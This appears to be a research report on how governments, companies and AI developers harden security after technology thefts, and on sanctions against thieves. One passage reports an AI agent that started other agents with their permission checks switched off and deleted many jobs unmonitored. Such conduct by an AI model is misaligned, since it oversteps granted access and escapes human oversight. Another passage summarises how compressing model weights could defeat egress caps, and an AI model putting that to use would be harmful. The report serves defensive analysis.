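The old contract clause remains in force, and companies still have to assess themselves, but they may not know how secure they are. In a survey by the consulting firm CyberSheath, reported by Cybersecurity Dive (2026), only two-thirds of contractors that submitted self-assessment scores in 2026 were very or extremely confident that the scores were accurate. The median contractor thought it was 70% ready for a certification review.

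Another survey, by the assessment company Redspin, found that 78.2% of respondents were continuing towards certification or already had it, while 21.9% had delayed or significantly slowed their efforts (MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026)). The first figure includes companies that were already certified, so it doesn't measure how many uncertified companies carried on. Both firms sell services to contractors that need to comply, so their surveys should be treated with some caution. Redspin also found that 75% to 84% of respondents had left their spending on various security measures unchanged, so stopping the certification programme hasn't led most of them to abandon security.

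The government can also sue. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with two related aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. It alleged that they billed the government between 2018 and 2024 while knowing they did not meet the security requirements. The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the allegations did not identify any breach. Such cases punish contractors that misstate their security, but they can come years later, whereas an outside assessor would check a company before it received the data.

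### Google after Aurora

Google moved much faster because it could change its own systems without asking anyone. In December 2009 it discovered that intruders in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and tried to read the email of human rights activists. The same campaign, known as Operation Aurora, targeted at least 20 other large companies. Google disclosed the attack on 12 January 2010 and made encrypted connections the default for Gmail at about the same time.

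Larger changes took years. Like most companies, Google had trusted computers inside its network more than those outside, so an intruder who reached one employee's machine could move on to others. Google replaced this approach with a system called BeyondCorp, in which being on the office network gives a user no special access. Each request to an internal service goes through a checkpoint and is granted or refused based on who the user is, whether the company recognises the device and whether the device is in good condition. Google published its first paper on the design in December 2014, almost five years after disclosing the attack.

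Google also gave employees physical security keys, which a fake login page can't copy. In 2018 it said that none of its more than 85,000 employees had fallen for a phishing attack on their work accounts since early 2017. This is Google's own claim, and it covers only phishing. BeyondCorp was built mainly to keep out people who shouldn't have access, but in 2022 and 2023 a Google engineer who already had access copied confidential files about the company's AI chips to a personal account.

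### The US government after SolarWinds

In 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers downloaded the updates, and the intruders then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. A security firm that was also a victim discovered the operation in December 2020. The US government imposed sanctions on Russia the following April.

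President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, five months after the SolarWinds breach was discovered. The White House linked the order to that breach, but also to an attack on Microsoft's email servers and another that had shut down a major fuel pipeline days earlier. The order gave agencies 180 days to adopt multifactor login and encryption. It also told them to keep better logs and called for new security standards for software the government buys.

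The government did much of the planning on time but fell behind on harder work such as logging. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that officials had fully completed 49 of the order's 55 leadership and oversight tasks. But only 3 of 23 large civilian agencies had reached the required advanced level of logging by the August 2023 deadline. Missing logs had also hampered the CIA's investigation of Vault 7.

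Software suppliers ended up with looser requirements. The government planned to make them sign a statement that they had followed secure practices, but didn't finish the form until March 2024. In January 2026 the White House budget office dropped the general requirement and let each agency decide whether to ask for the statement. As with CMMC, officials objected to the paperwork, and only the demand on outside companies didn't last.

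### Microsoft and the stolen key

When someone logs in to a cloud service, it issues a token that proves who they are, signed with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can forge tokens for other people. In May 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it work for business and government accounts too.

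The State Department detected a breach of its email in June 2023 through an alert its staff had written and detailed logs that came only with a more expensive Microsoft licence. The attackers stole about 60,000 emails from that department alone, and the breach showed why such logs shouldn't be an optional extra. In July, Microsoft agreed to give the logs to more customers.

Executive Order 14028 had created a Cyber Safety Review Board to study major incidents. In April 2024, the board reported that the Microsoft intrusion had been preventable, and blamed a series of avoidable errors and a corporate culture that gave security too little priority. Microsoft had stopped replacing the consumer keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused a large outage, so a key from 2016 still worked seven years later. At the time of the report, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained that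 key.

The board compared this with Google's response to Aurora. Google had automated the replacement of keys where possible and begun recording many of the tokens it issued in a database, so that it could recognise one it hadn't issued. A stolen key would be much less useful against such a system. Microsoft could have learned from Aurora, but did so only after its own breach more than a decade later.

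Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. That month, Russian hackers got into an old test account that had no multifactor login, and from there they reached senior executives' email. Microsoft noticed only in January 2024. The initiative was too new to have prevented the breach, but most companies had known about multifactor login for years. After the board's report, Microsoft expanded the programme and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security.

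The board no longer provides this kind of scrutiny. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

### Whether breached companies invest more in security

Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022), in *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, used job advertisements to study how typical victims respond, which famous cases can't show. They matched records of data breaches with vacancies at individual firms and used a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in a breached firm's advertising after the breach and subtracts the change over the same period at firms without a breach. The result is the estimated effect of the breach, provided advertising in the two groups would otherwise have changed similarly.

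In the final version of the study, the probability that a firm advertised a cybersecurity job rose by about two percentage points after a breach. The average breached firm was prepared to spend about $62,000 more a year on wages, including those for extra vacancies in public relations and law. Firms often sought public relations staff before security staff. In a presentation of an earlier version, Bana and colleagues called the hiring effect small relative to the severity of the attacks.

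An earlier working paper, *Cybersecurity Hiring in Response to Data Breaches* (2021), found that much of the new demand for staff after breaches was for people to manage and develop security strategy.

Breaches affected security hiring more when they drew a lot of public attention. This is consistent with what happened at the weapons laboratories in 1999. It also suggests that a company that keeps a theft secret, as OpenAI did in 2023, avoids one of the main pressures to improve its security.

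Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum (2023), in *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement*, suggest that companies have too little incentive to prevent another data breach because a breach can hurt customers badly while barely affecting the company's operations. Stolen trade secrets are different because the company itself loses an advantage. The theft of model weights could do both kinds of harm.

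The hiring study is a limited guide to technology theft. It mostly concerns personal data, and a job advertisement doesn't show that a firm hired anyone or improved its security. A firm might also buy software, hire consultants or retrain its staff, none of which would appear in the data.

### How common, how fast and how complete

| Victim | Breach | Discovered | Main response | Enforcement | Later incident |
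|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratories | 1984–92, alleged | 1995 | Directive in 1998, law in October 1999 | New agency from March 2000 | Missing drives, 2000 |
| Defence contractors | By 2009 | By April 2009 | Contract clause, November 2013 | Self-assessment under CMMC from 2025, lawsuits | Navy contractor, 2018 |
| Google | 2009 | December 2009 | Encryption in 2010, then BeyondCorp | Internal | Theft by an engineer, 2022–23 |
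| Federal agencies | 2020 | December 2020 | Executive order, May 2021 | Audits, supplier statements until 2026 | Stolen government email, 2023 |
| Microsoft | By May 2023 | June 2023 | Secure Future Initiative, November 2023 | Internal, executive pay from 2024 | Executives' email, from November 2023 |

The cases are better evidence that hardening is slow and partial than that it is the most common response to a breach, though people often claim both. Every victim in the table suffered another serious incident, although the later incidents often involved a different route, and some began before the reforms had had time to work.

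Hardening was slow mainly where the victim had to get others to act. Google and Microsoft announced changes within months, and a president took five months to give orders to federal agencies. Congress acted seven months after the weapons laboratories were in the news. The Pentagon took more than 16 years to get a certification scheme into contracts with private companies, which could point to real costs and had time to lobby against it. Even the quick responses began with easy measures, and more ambitious measures took years.

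It is harder to establish whether hardening is the most common response. These cases are famous partly because they led to reforms, so hardening would look common among them even if most victims did nothing. The hiring study avoids that problem, and its average effect is small. That average doesn't show what share of victims made lasting changes, because some firms may have done a lot and others nothing.

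## Security hardening at AI companies

AI companies have tightened their security considerably since 2024, although no theft of a frontier model's weights is publicly known. The weapons laboratories and defence contractors mostly acted after a loss or a scandal, whereas AI companies' largest changes have more often followed a rival's progress or an advance in their own models.

### Restricting access

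The simplest way to protect weights is to give fewer people access to them, since anyone with access could take a bribe or open a malicious attachment. But researchers benefit from broad access because they constantly run, adjust and compare models. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about how AI might develop, Dean (2025) assumed that around 1,000 employees at leading American companies could work directly with weights in late 2024.

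A company can keep a model's weights on a few central servers and let staff reach them only through a program. Researchers can use the program to run the model or start a training job, but it has no command for copying the weights. RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) requires such software.

Some engineers still need the weights file itself, for example to move it to a new data centre. Under two-party authorisation, one engineer requests access and gives a reason, a second person approves the request, and the system typically opens access for a limited time and records both names. A thief then needs two corrupt employees or two stolen accounts. This works less well if approvers click through requests without reading them, or if programs can reach the weights without approval.

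Training methods need different protection from model weights because an employee can memorise them. Dean supposes that an important secret might fit in one kilobyte, two billion times smaller than a 2-terabyte weights file. A company can split such secrets between teams and let only approved people see each project's documents. An employee who leaves for a rival then takes only one team's methods. However, researchers can't learn from other teams' results, and may repeat experiments that have already failed.

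Protected hardware deals with a weakness in ordinary encryption. A company can encrypt weights in storage, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before using them, and a hacker who controls the machine can then read them from its memory. With confidential computing, the chip has a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. It works roughly like this:

1. The chip sends a signed statement of which software it is running.
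2. A separate server checks the statement and releases the decryption key only if the company has approved that software.
3. The chip decrypts and runs the weights inside the protected area.

Confidential computing should prevent even the data centre's owner from copying model weights, unless the chip itself has a flaw. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked it the fourth most important priority in AI security. They ranked a purpose-built, tamper-resistant module for storing weights eighth, but it still has to be designed.

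### Capping outgoing traffic

A company can also limit how much data leaves the computers that hold the weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the company lets only 10 gigabytes out per day, a thief who used the entire allowance would need 200 days to copy them, and the company would have that long to notice. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) claim in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that attackers could shrink weights 16 to 100 times with little loss of performance, which would cut the 200 days to between 2 and 12.5.

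The longer a theft takes, the more chances the company has to catch the thief. Brown and colleagues calculate the thief's chance of success as (1 − *p*)^*T*, where *p* is the daily chance of detection and *T* is the number of days the theft takes. With a 1% daily chance of detection, the thief would succeed about 13% of the time if the theft took 200 days, but about 88% of the time if it took 12.5 days.

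A thief can compress a stolen model heavily because the file doesn't have to work immediately. The method replaces groups of numbers in the model with entries from a short list of similar groups, and the thief later repairs the damage with extra training. The strongest result comes from Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model. Brown and colleagues reduced it to 1.15 bits per parameter and retrained it on a billion tokens, after which its accuracy on a general-knowledge test was only 1.6% lower. They call this 16-fold compression, although going from the usual 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

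It is less clear that this would work on a frontier model. When compressed to 1.52 bits, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 scored only 48.5% on the same test, compared with about 70% for the intact model. It was retrained much less, which may explain the drop. Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress, because the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model stayed very close to the originals. Easier compression would help a thief, but similar weights don't guarantee that the compressed model performs well.

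As a defence, the paper favours a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that lets the owner recognise a stolen copy. The watermark can't prevent a theft, but it could give investigators evidence to use in public without revealing an intelligence source.

A cap as low as 10 gigabytes is also unrealistic for a popular chatbot. Brown and colleagues assume that the average user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes, so 10 gigabytes would serve only about 330,000 people a day. A limit this low suits storage or research computers better than a public service, which would have to rely more on checking replies for hidden data. A thief might also copy different parts of the model from several data centres at once.

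### What prompted the changes

| Change | Trigger | Breach beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's security levels, February 2025 | Possible dangerous capabilities | None cited |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 might help someone make weapons | None cited |
| OpenAI's restrictions, reported in July 2025 | Fear of spying, a Chinese rival | Alleged distillation |
| Anthropic's repair of a contractor platform, April 2026 | Unauthorised use of its models | Yes |
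| OpenAI's controls for stopping dangerous tasks, 2026 | Intrusion into Hugging Face | Containment failure |

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had overhauled its security. Staff could discuss some projects only with colleagues approved for those projects. OpenAI kept some of its technology on offline computers, blocked outside connections unless someone had authorised them, and required fingerprint scans to enter certain rooms. It had started tightening security earlier but reportedly sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

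OpenAI's new security measures would do little against distillation, which requires only user accounts and the model's answers. They make much more sense as protection against spies and departing employees. DeepSeek's success may have persuaded OpenAI that its secrets were worth more to a competitor than it had thought. If so, the alleged copying prompted the measures, but they mainly addressed other threats. The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum was not the reported trigger.

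Anthropic's written policy required stronger security for any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had this capability, so it applied the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard as a precaution. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* dates the decision to the model's development, before there was any incident to react to.

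Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation, "preliminary" limits on outgoing traffic and software that lets staff computers run only approved programs. The company said in its accompanying report that its first version would almost certainly not be perfect.

ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and doesn't correspond exactly to RAND's SL3. It covers criminal groups, corporate spies and untargeted state hacking, but not sophisticated insiders or states that devise new attacks. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company fell short even of this standard. Weights are no safer than the cloud companies' computers that hold them, and the essay argues that Anthropic probably couldn't withstand a spying team inside one of those companies. It gives no evidence that such a team has tried. Confidential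 computing would help with this risk.

Google DeepMind also ties security to capabilities. In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, it recommended roughly SL2 for models that could substantially help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. SL2 does not account for insiders, so Google's recommendation for weapons risks was weaker than Anthropic's standard. Google addressed these recommendations to the whole industry, and they don't show how secure its own systems were.

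A capability threshold can make a company act before a breach occurs, but the company writes the threshold and can change it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold, which is separate from the threshold behind ASL-3. The novel-weapons threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may significantly help dangerous people but do not meet the new definition.

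### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of large companies access to Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Later that month Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users had gained access to the model. The next day Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

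Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* retells Bloomberg's account, in which a contractor's employee guessed the model's online location from how Anthropic had named earlier models. A hack of Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI, had exposed the naming pattern. The unauthorized users reportedly asked the model only for harmless things, such as websites, to avoid attracting attention.

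Anthropic gave a somewhat different account in August. After an outside tip, it found that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets software use a model. The route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Nobody took weights or customer data. The Next Web does not connect this account with Bloomberg's story, but the month, the model and the contractors match, so both probably describe the same incident.

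Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outsider and fixed the flaw that day. Its own monitoring had missed the access for weeks. Fixing one flaw is closer to cleanup than to hardening.

A larger problem on the same platforms was that the biological-weapons filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026, leaving 133 million exchanges with about 50,000 people unfiltered. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but said that finding the gap made other unknown problems more likely. It is unclear whether the tip about the contractors led Anthropic to the gap.

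Anthropic has since moved towards keeping customers' conversations with its most capable models for 30 days. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document, gives as one reason that Anthropic had caught several attacks made through compromised accounts and keys only by comparing many requests over time. That links the change to real attacks, though not to the Mythos incident.

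Anthropic also changed its controls after one of its AI agents deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive group of computers. An employee had given the agent an open-ended task, and old instructions led it to start other agents with their permission checks switched off. Nobody was monitoring them, and Anthropic noticed only because the jobs disappeared. It has since added blocks that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees on such computers. An intruder who took control of one of the unmonitored agents would also have been able to act without permission checks.

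Some fixes have come from testing rather than from an incident. In early 2026, an employee of METR, a research group that tests AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has repaired some of them.

### How secure the companies are now

The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people when it reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. It also quoted Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, as saying they were "not even fully" at SL3, according to Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

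Daily Sabah noted that neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment. Gupta, however, reports that Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem required continued cooperation between companies and governments. Gupta records no reply from OpenAI.

Anthropic's August document makes the claim easier to believe. The company wrote that its protections were not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states using new attack methods, and that no frontier developer could yet stop them. It listed ten controls but blacked out caveats on six, so outsiders can't tell how well they work. RAND's SL3 includes protection against insiders, which may be where Anthropic falls short.

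Dean forecast in April 2025 that the leading American companies would remain at SL2 until 2026 and then reach SL3. If the Financial Times is right, they are roughly on his schedule or slightly behind it. The step from SL3 to SL4 is much larger. In RAND's definitions, as Dean summarises them, SL3 is meant to withstand an attacker with about ten experienced people and up to $1 million, SL4 one with about 100 people and $10 million, and SL5 one with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion.

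### What SL4 and SL5 would cost

Rosen said that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow the companies' research. On an isolated network, a researcher can't simply download a new software library or send results to a colleague elsewhere. Someone has to inspect each delivery of data, code or equipment. When fewer people have access to the model, each of them has to do more of the work.

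Isolation costs even more for models that customers use, because a company can't sell access to a model that nobody outside can reach. It could more easily isolate models before their release. The Cipher Brief opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the government should concentrate on these models because they are the most advanced and the most useful to a rival.

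Dean estimates that getting from SL3 to SL5 would take about a year even if the government made it a top priority. Security professionals he polled at workshops also tended to expect it would take more than six months with that level of help. His scenario includes AI systems that are better than humans at cybersecurity, so it might take longer without them.

Anthropic recommends more security than it reportedly has. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's policy recommends SL4 for the industry, including protection against a developer's own chief executive. One argument for requiring SL4 of every developer is that the first company to adopt it voluntarily would be delayed while its competitors kept working at full speed.

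Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, takes that view. She told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to". Rosen puts more emphasis on help, such as classified threat assessments and access to specialists. The Cipher Brief article also recommends making a federal agency responsible for the industry's security, and Gekker and colleagues want public money for measures that a company can't justify commercially. Some of them disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services, so they could profit from this funding.

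Others doubt that money and government help would be enough. The Cipher Brief article calls for action but acknowledges that some experts think commercial products and standard practices cannot currently defend an internet-connected system against a state. That doesn't rule out SL5, which would take the weights off such networks. But the government has lost secrets from its own restricted systems too, as when a CIA employee copied the agency's hacking tools.

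Adequate security may also be getting harder for the companies to achieve. Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect as it adds computers from suppliers with uneven security, and as AI helps attackers faster than it helps defenders. It also points out that blocking distillation and checking customers more carefully makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

Dean considers SL5 almost impossible to reach for training methods while even one spy or coerced employee knows them. In his scenario, the leading American company cuts the number of people who know its methods from about 2,000 to 200 and then to around 100 during 2027, but does not reach SL5 for its secrets until 2028.

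## Sanctions and prosecutions for stolen strategic technology

Governments usually sanction or prosecute the person who took the technology or a company that hoped to profit from it. They have been more reluctant to punish a foreign state, even when confident that its spies were responsible.

### What each measure requires

Criminal charges require the most evidence. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created the offences of theft of trade secrets, with up to 10 years in prison per count, and economic espionage, with up to 15. Economic espionage also requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* calls this foreign connection the whole difference between the two charges. Prosecutors have to convince a jury with evidence they can use in open court,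 which they couldn't do against Theodore Hall. They also need the defendant in custody, and neither China nor Russia extradites its own citizens.

The US government can add a company to the Entity List without proving a theft or getting a judge's approval. A committee of officials from several departments decides by majority vote. It must have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Removing a company requires a unanimous vote. Because the list restricts exports, it hurts only companies that need American goods or foreign goods made with American technology.

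Blocking sanctions target money instead. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat. The Treasury can then freeze the American assets of anyone who meets the criteria in the president's order, and Americans may no longer do business with them or with companies they own at least half of. President Obama created such a programme for hacking in April 2015 with Executive Order 13694. It covers stealing trade secrets by computer for commercial gain, but is much less suited to physical theft or to engineers who memorise secrets.

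The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law on 5 January 2023, covers trade-secret theft by any method. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) sets out the conditions for sanctions. The president must determine that a foreign person or company knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of American trade secrets. The theft must also be reasonably likely to cause, or have materially contributed to, a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy or the economy. The Act also covers anyone who gave the theft significant support, and chief executives and board members of the companies involved.

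The president must impose at least five of twelve listed measures on a company, which include freezing its property, adding it to the Entity List, banning bank transfers and banning American investment in it. An individual loses access to property and US visas. These penalties are mandatory, but only once the president has decided that someone meets the Act's conditions. The government didn't use the Act for more than three years.

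Congress can pass a law banning a named company's imports. A company whose secrets were stolen can also ask the US International Trade Commission to block imports that a competitor made with them. In a 2011 case about Chinese railway wheels, an appeals court confirmed that the commission can do this even when the theft happened abroad. The president can overrule the commission on policy grounds, but a company doesn't need the president's support to bring a case. An import ban does little against a thief who wants the technology only for use in its own country.

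Cutting off aid works only against a country that receives it. In the 1970s Pakistan did.

### Khan's centrifuges and the aid to Pakistan

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working in 1972 for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium. In 1974 he spent 16 days helping translate secret documents about its newest centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate out the kind of uranium a bomb needs. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with designs and knowledge of the suppliers, and the country built an enrichment plant.

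In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison for trying to obtain secrets by letter. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 1985 because the authorities had not served the summons properly, and there was no second trial. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan in 1975 and again in 1986, so that it could keep watching him.

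In April 1979, President Carter cut off most US aid to Pakistan under the Symington Amendment, a 1976 law aimed at countries that import enrichment equipment without accepting international safeguards. Pakistan's enrichment plant triggered the cutoff, and the law would have applied even if the designs had been bought rather than stolen.

The cut-off lasted less than three years. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. Carter soon offered $400 million in aid, which Pakistan's ruler, Zia ul-Haq, dismissed as "peanuts". In 1981 the Reagan administration agreed on $3.2 billion over six years, and Congress allowed it to waive the Symington Amendment for Pakistan.

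Pakistan went on enriching uranium throughout, and American policy followed events in Afghanistan more closely than Pakistan's progress on enrichment. The United States stopped most aid again in October 1990, the year after Soviet troops left Afghanistan. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The United States eased its sanctions after the attacks of September 2001, when it again wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

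### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker controlled by Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers that controlled the machines. The sale involved no theft, but it broke the rules of CoCom, the body through which Western allies kept sensitive technology from communist countries. The sellers evaded the rules by misdescribing the equipment. A former employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in December 1985.

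A precisely shaped propeller makes less noise, so the machines could have helped Soviet submarines avoid detection. When the story became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. The Senate voted to ban all of Toshiba's products for at least two years.

American companies that relied on Toshiba's parts lobbied against the ban, and the law Congress passed in August 1988 was much narrower. It banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years from that December. The two parent companies lost only US government contracts for the same period. In Japan, a court gave two Toshiba Machine executives suspended sentences and fined the company 2 million yen, or about $16,000.

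The scandal had more effect on governments than on the companies. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five and hired more inspectors, and Norway also tightened its controls. Both were American allies with a lot to lose from a long quarrel with the United States. The Soviet Union kept the machines despite the bans and reforms. The machines' military importance is uncertain, because some Soviet submarines had become quieter before they arrived.

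### Fujian Jinhua and Micron

Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed company, planned to make DRAM, the main type of computer memory. It worked with UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker that had hired engineers from the local subsidiary of Micron, an American memory company. Micron accused the engineers of bringing its designs with them and sued in December 2017.

On 29 October 2018 the Commerce Department announced that it was adding Jinhua to the Entity List. Its stated reason was that Jinhua's production could threaten the survival of American companies that supplied memory chips for US military systems. Three days later the Justice Department unsealed charges against Jinhua, UMC and three individuals.

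The listing worked within days because Jinhua's new factory depended on American chipmaking machines. The suppliers withdrew their engineers, UMC suspended its work on the project, and production stalled before the factory reached large volumes.

The criminal case took much longer. UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in October 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Micron and Jinhua settled their own dispute in December 2023. In February 2024 a federal judge acquitted Jinhua after a non-jury trial because prosecutors had not proved that the company had misused Micron's secrets. Jinhua had by then been on the Entity List for more than five years, and it remained there after the acquittal.

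A court would have acted far too late to protect Micron, which supports the case for quick sanctions. However, the government crippled a company for a theft it later failed to prove, which raises a concern about fairness. Commerce never needed to prove the theft because it had based the listing on a risk to national security. The listing also stopped only that company. Another Chinese firm, ChangXin Memory Technologies, became a large DRAM producer in the following years.

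### When the thief is an intelligence service

In April 2015 officials discovered that hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on US government employees. The hackers took data on about 22 million people, including detailed background checks on applicants for security clearances. In June James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect. The Obama administration did not formally blame Beijing, partly because it didn't want to reveal how it knew.

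The US government also imposed no sanctions over the theft. Executive Order 13694, then only weeks old, had a clause on stolen personal data, but it required a commercial or financial motive, and this looked like ordinary spying. Clapper admitted that the United States would have done the same if it could.

The administration did prepare sanctions over a different problem, Chinese hacking of American companies. After newspapers reported the sanctions plans in August, Beijing sent a senior official to Washington. On 25 September 2015 Obama and President Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. The agreement did not forbid theft from government files.

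The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen by about 90% in two years. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the threat of sanctions may not have caused it. FireEye credited a reorganisation of China's military and earlier American measures, such as the indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014. Hackers may also have become better at hiding. By late 2018 US officials were openly accusing China of breaking the agreement.

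The SolarWinds operation was also espionage, but it led to a harsher response. On 15 April 2021, four months after the discovery, the Biden administration formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. It expelled 10 diplomats, sanctioned six Russian technology companies and barred American banks from buying newly issued Russian government bonds. These measures were also a response to election interference and other Russian actions, so SolarWinds alone might have led to milder ones. Executive Order 14028, issued in May, dealt with the government's own security.

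Russia expelled 10 American diplomats in return, and its hackers continued their attacks. Microsoft reported that from May 2021 the same group targeted at least 140 companies that resell or manage cloud services and broke into as many as 14. The group also gained access to Microsoft executives' email in November 2023.

More recent sanctions over Chinese hacking have mostly targeted contractors and named individuals. In March 2024 the Treasury sanctioned a Wuhan company that it described as a front for China's Ministry of State Security, along with two men affiliated with the company, according to Northeast Herald's *US Treasury sanctions China-linked hackers for targeting American critical infrastructure* (2024), but it did not sanction the ministry itself.

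In January 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions after Chinese hackers broke into its computers. Hoy's *EE.UU sanciona a ciberactores vinculados a China* names the targets as Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai hacker with ties to China's Ministry of State Security, and a Sichuan cybersecurity company involved in a separate campaign against American telephone companies. The State Department also offered up to $10 million for information on hackers working for foreign governments.

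A sanction announced soon after a breach is disclosed may be a response to a different attack. Insurance Journal (2025) noted that an earlier set of sanctions came only days after the United States disclosed the Treasury intrusion. Those sanctions punished a different Chinese company for a different campaign.

### Peter Williams and the Russian broker

The 2023 Act was first used after an insider theft. Peter Williams, an Australian, was a general manager at an American defence contractor that made exploits, which are programs that use hidden flaws to break into phones and computers. The contractor sold them only to the US government and selected allies. Over three years, Williams stole eight components and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. His contracts with the broker also included payments for later technical support.

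Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025, and a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026. He also had to give up $1.3 million, a house and luxury goods. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts his employer's loss at $35 million, while he stood to earn at most $4 million.

On the day of the sentencing, the State Department sanctioned the broker Sergey Zelenyuk, his St Petersburg company Operation Zero, and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates under the 2023 Act. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* confirms that this was the Act's first use. The Treasury also sanctioned these three, along with four other people and companies, under Executive Order 13694.

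Operation Zero openly advertised that it sold to the Russian government, but neither department named a Russian government body. The State Department said Zelenyuk had probably set up the Emirati affiliate partly to get around restrictions on Russian bank accounts. The new measures may make it harder for him to pay another insider, but whoever bought the eight components can still use them.

The case shows how much a prosecution can help with sanctions. Williams had admitted what he stole and sold, so the government could justify its action against the buyer without revealing secret intelligence. It imposed the sanctions less than four months after his guilty plea.

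### Linwei Ding and Google's AI secrets

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about AI chips in 2022 and 2023. The files described the hardware, networks and software that Google uses to train large models. While still working at Google, he discussed a job with one Chinese technology company and founded another, Zhisuan. He once had an intern use his badge so he would seem to be in the office while he was in China. A Zhisuan document from November 2023 mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

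Officials had reason to want a strong case because the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme under the first Trump administration, had led to a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022. The Wire China describes Ding's alleged theft, from an important American company working on a critical technology, as just the kind of case the department wanted to focus on.

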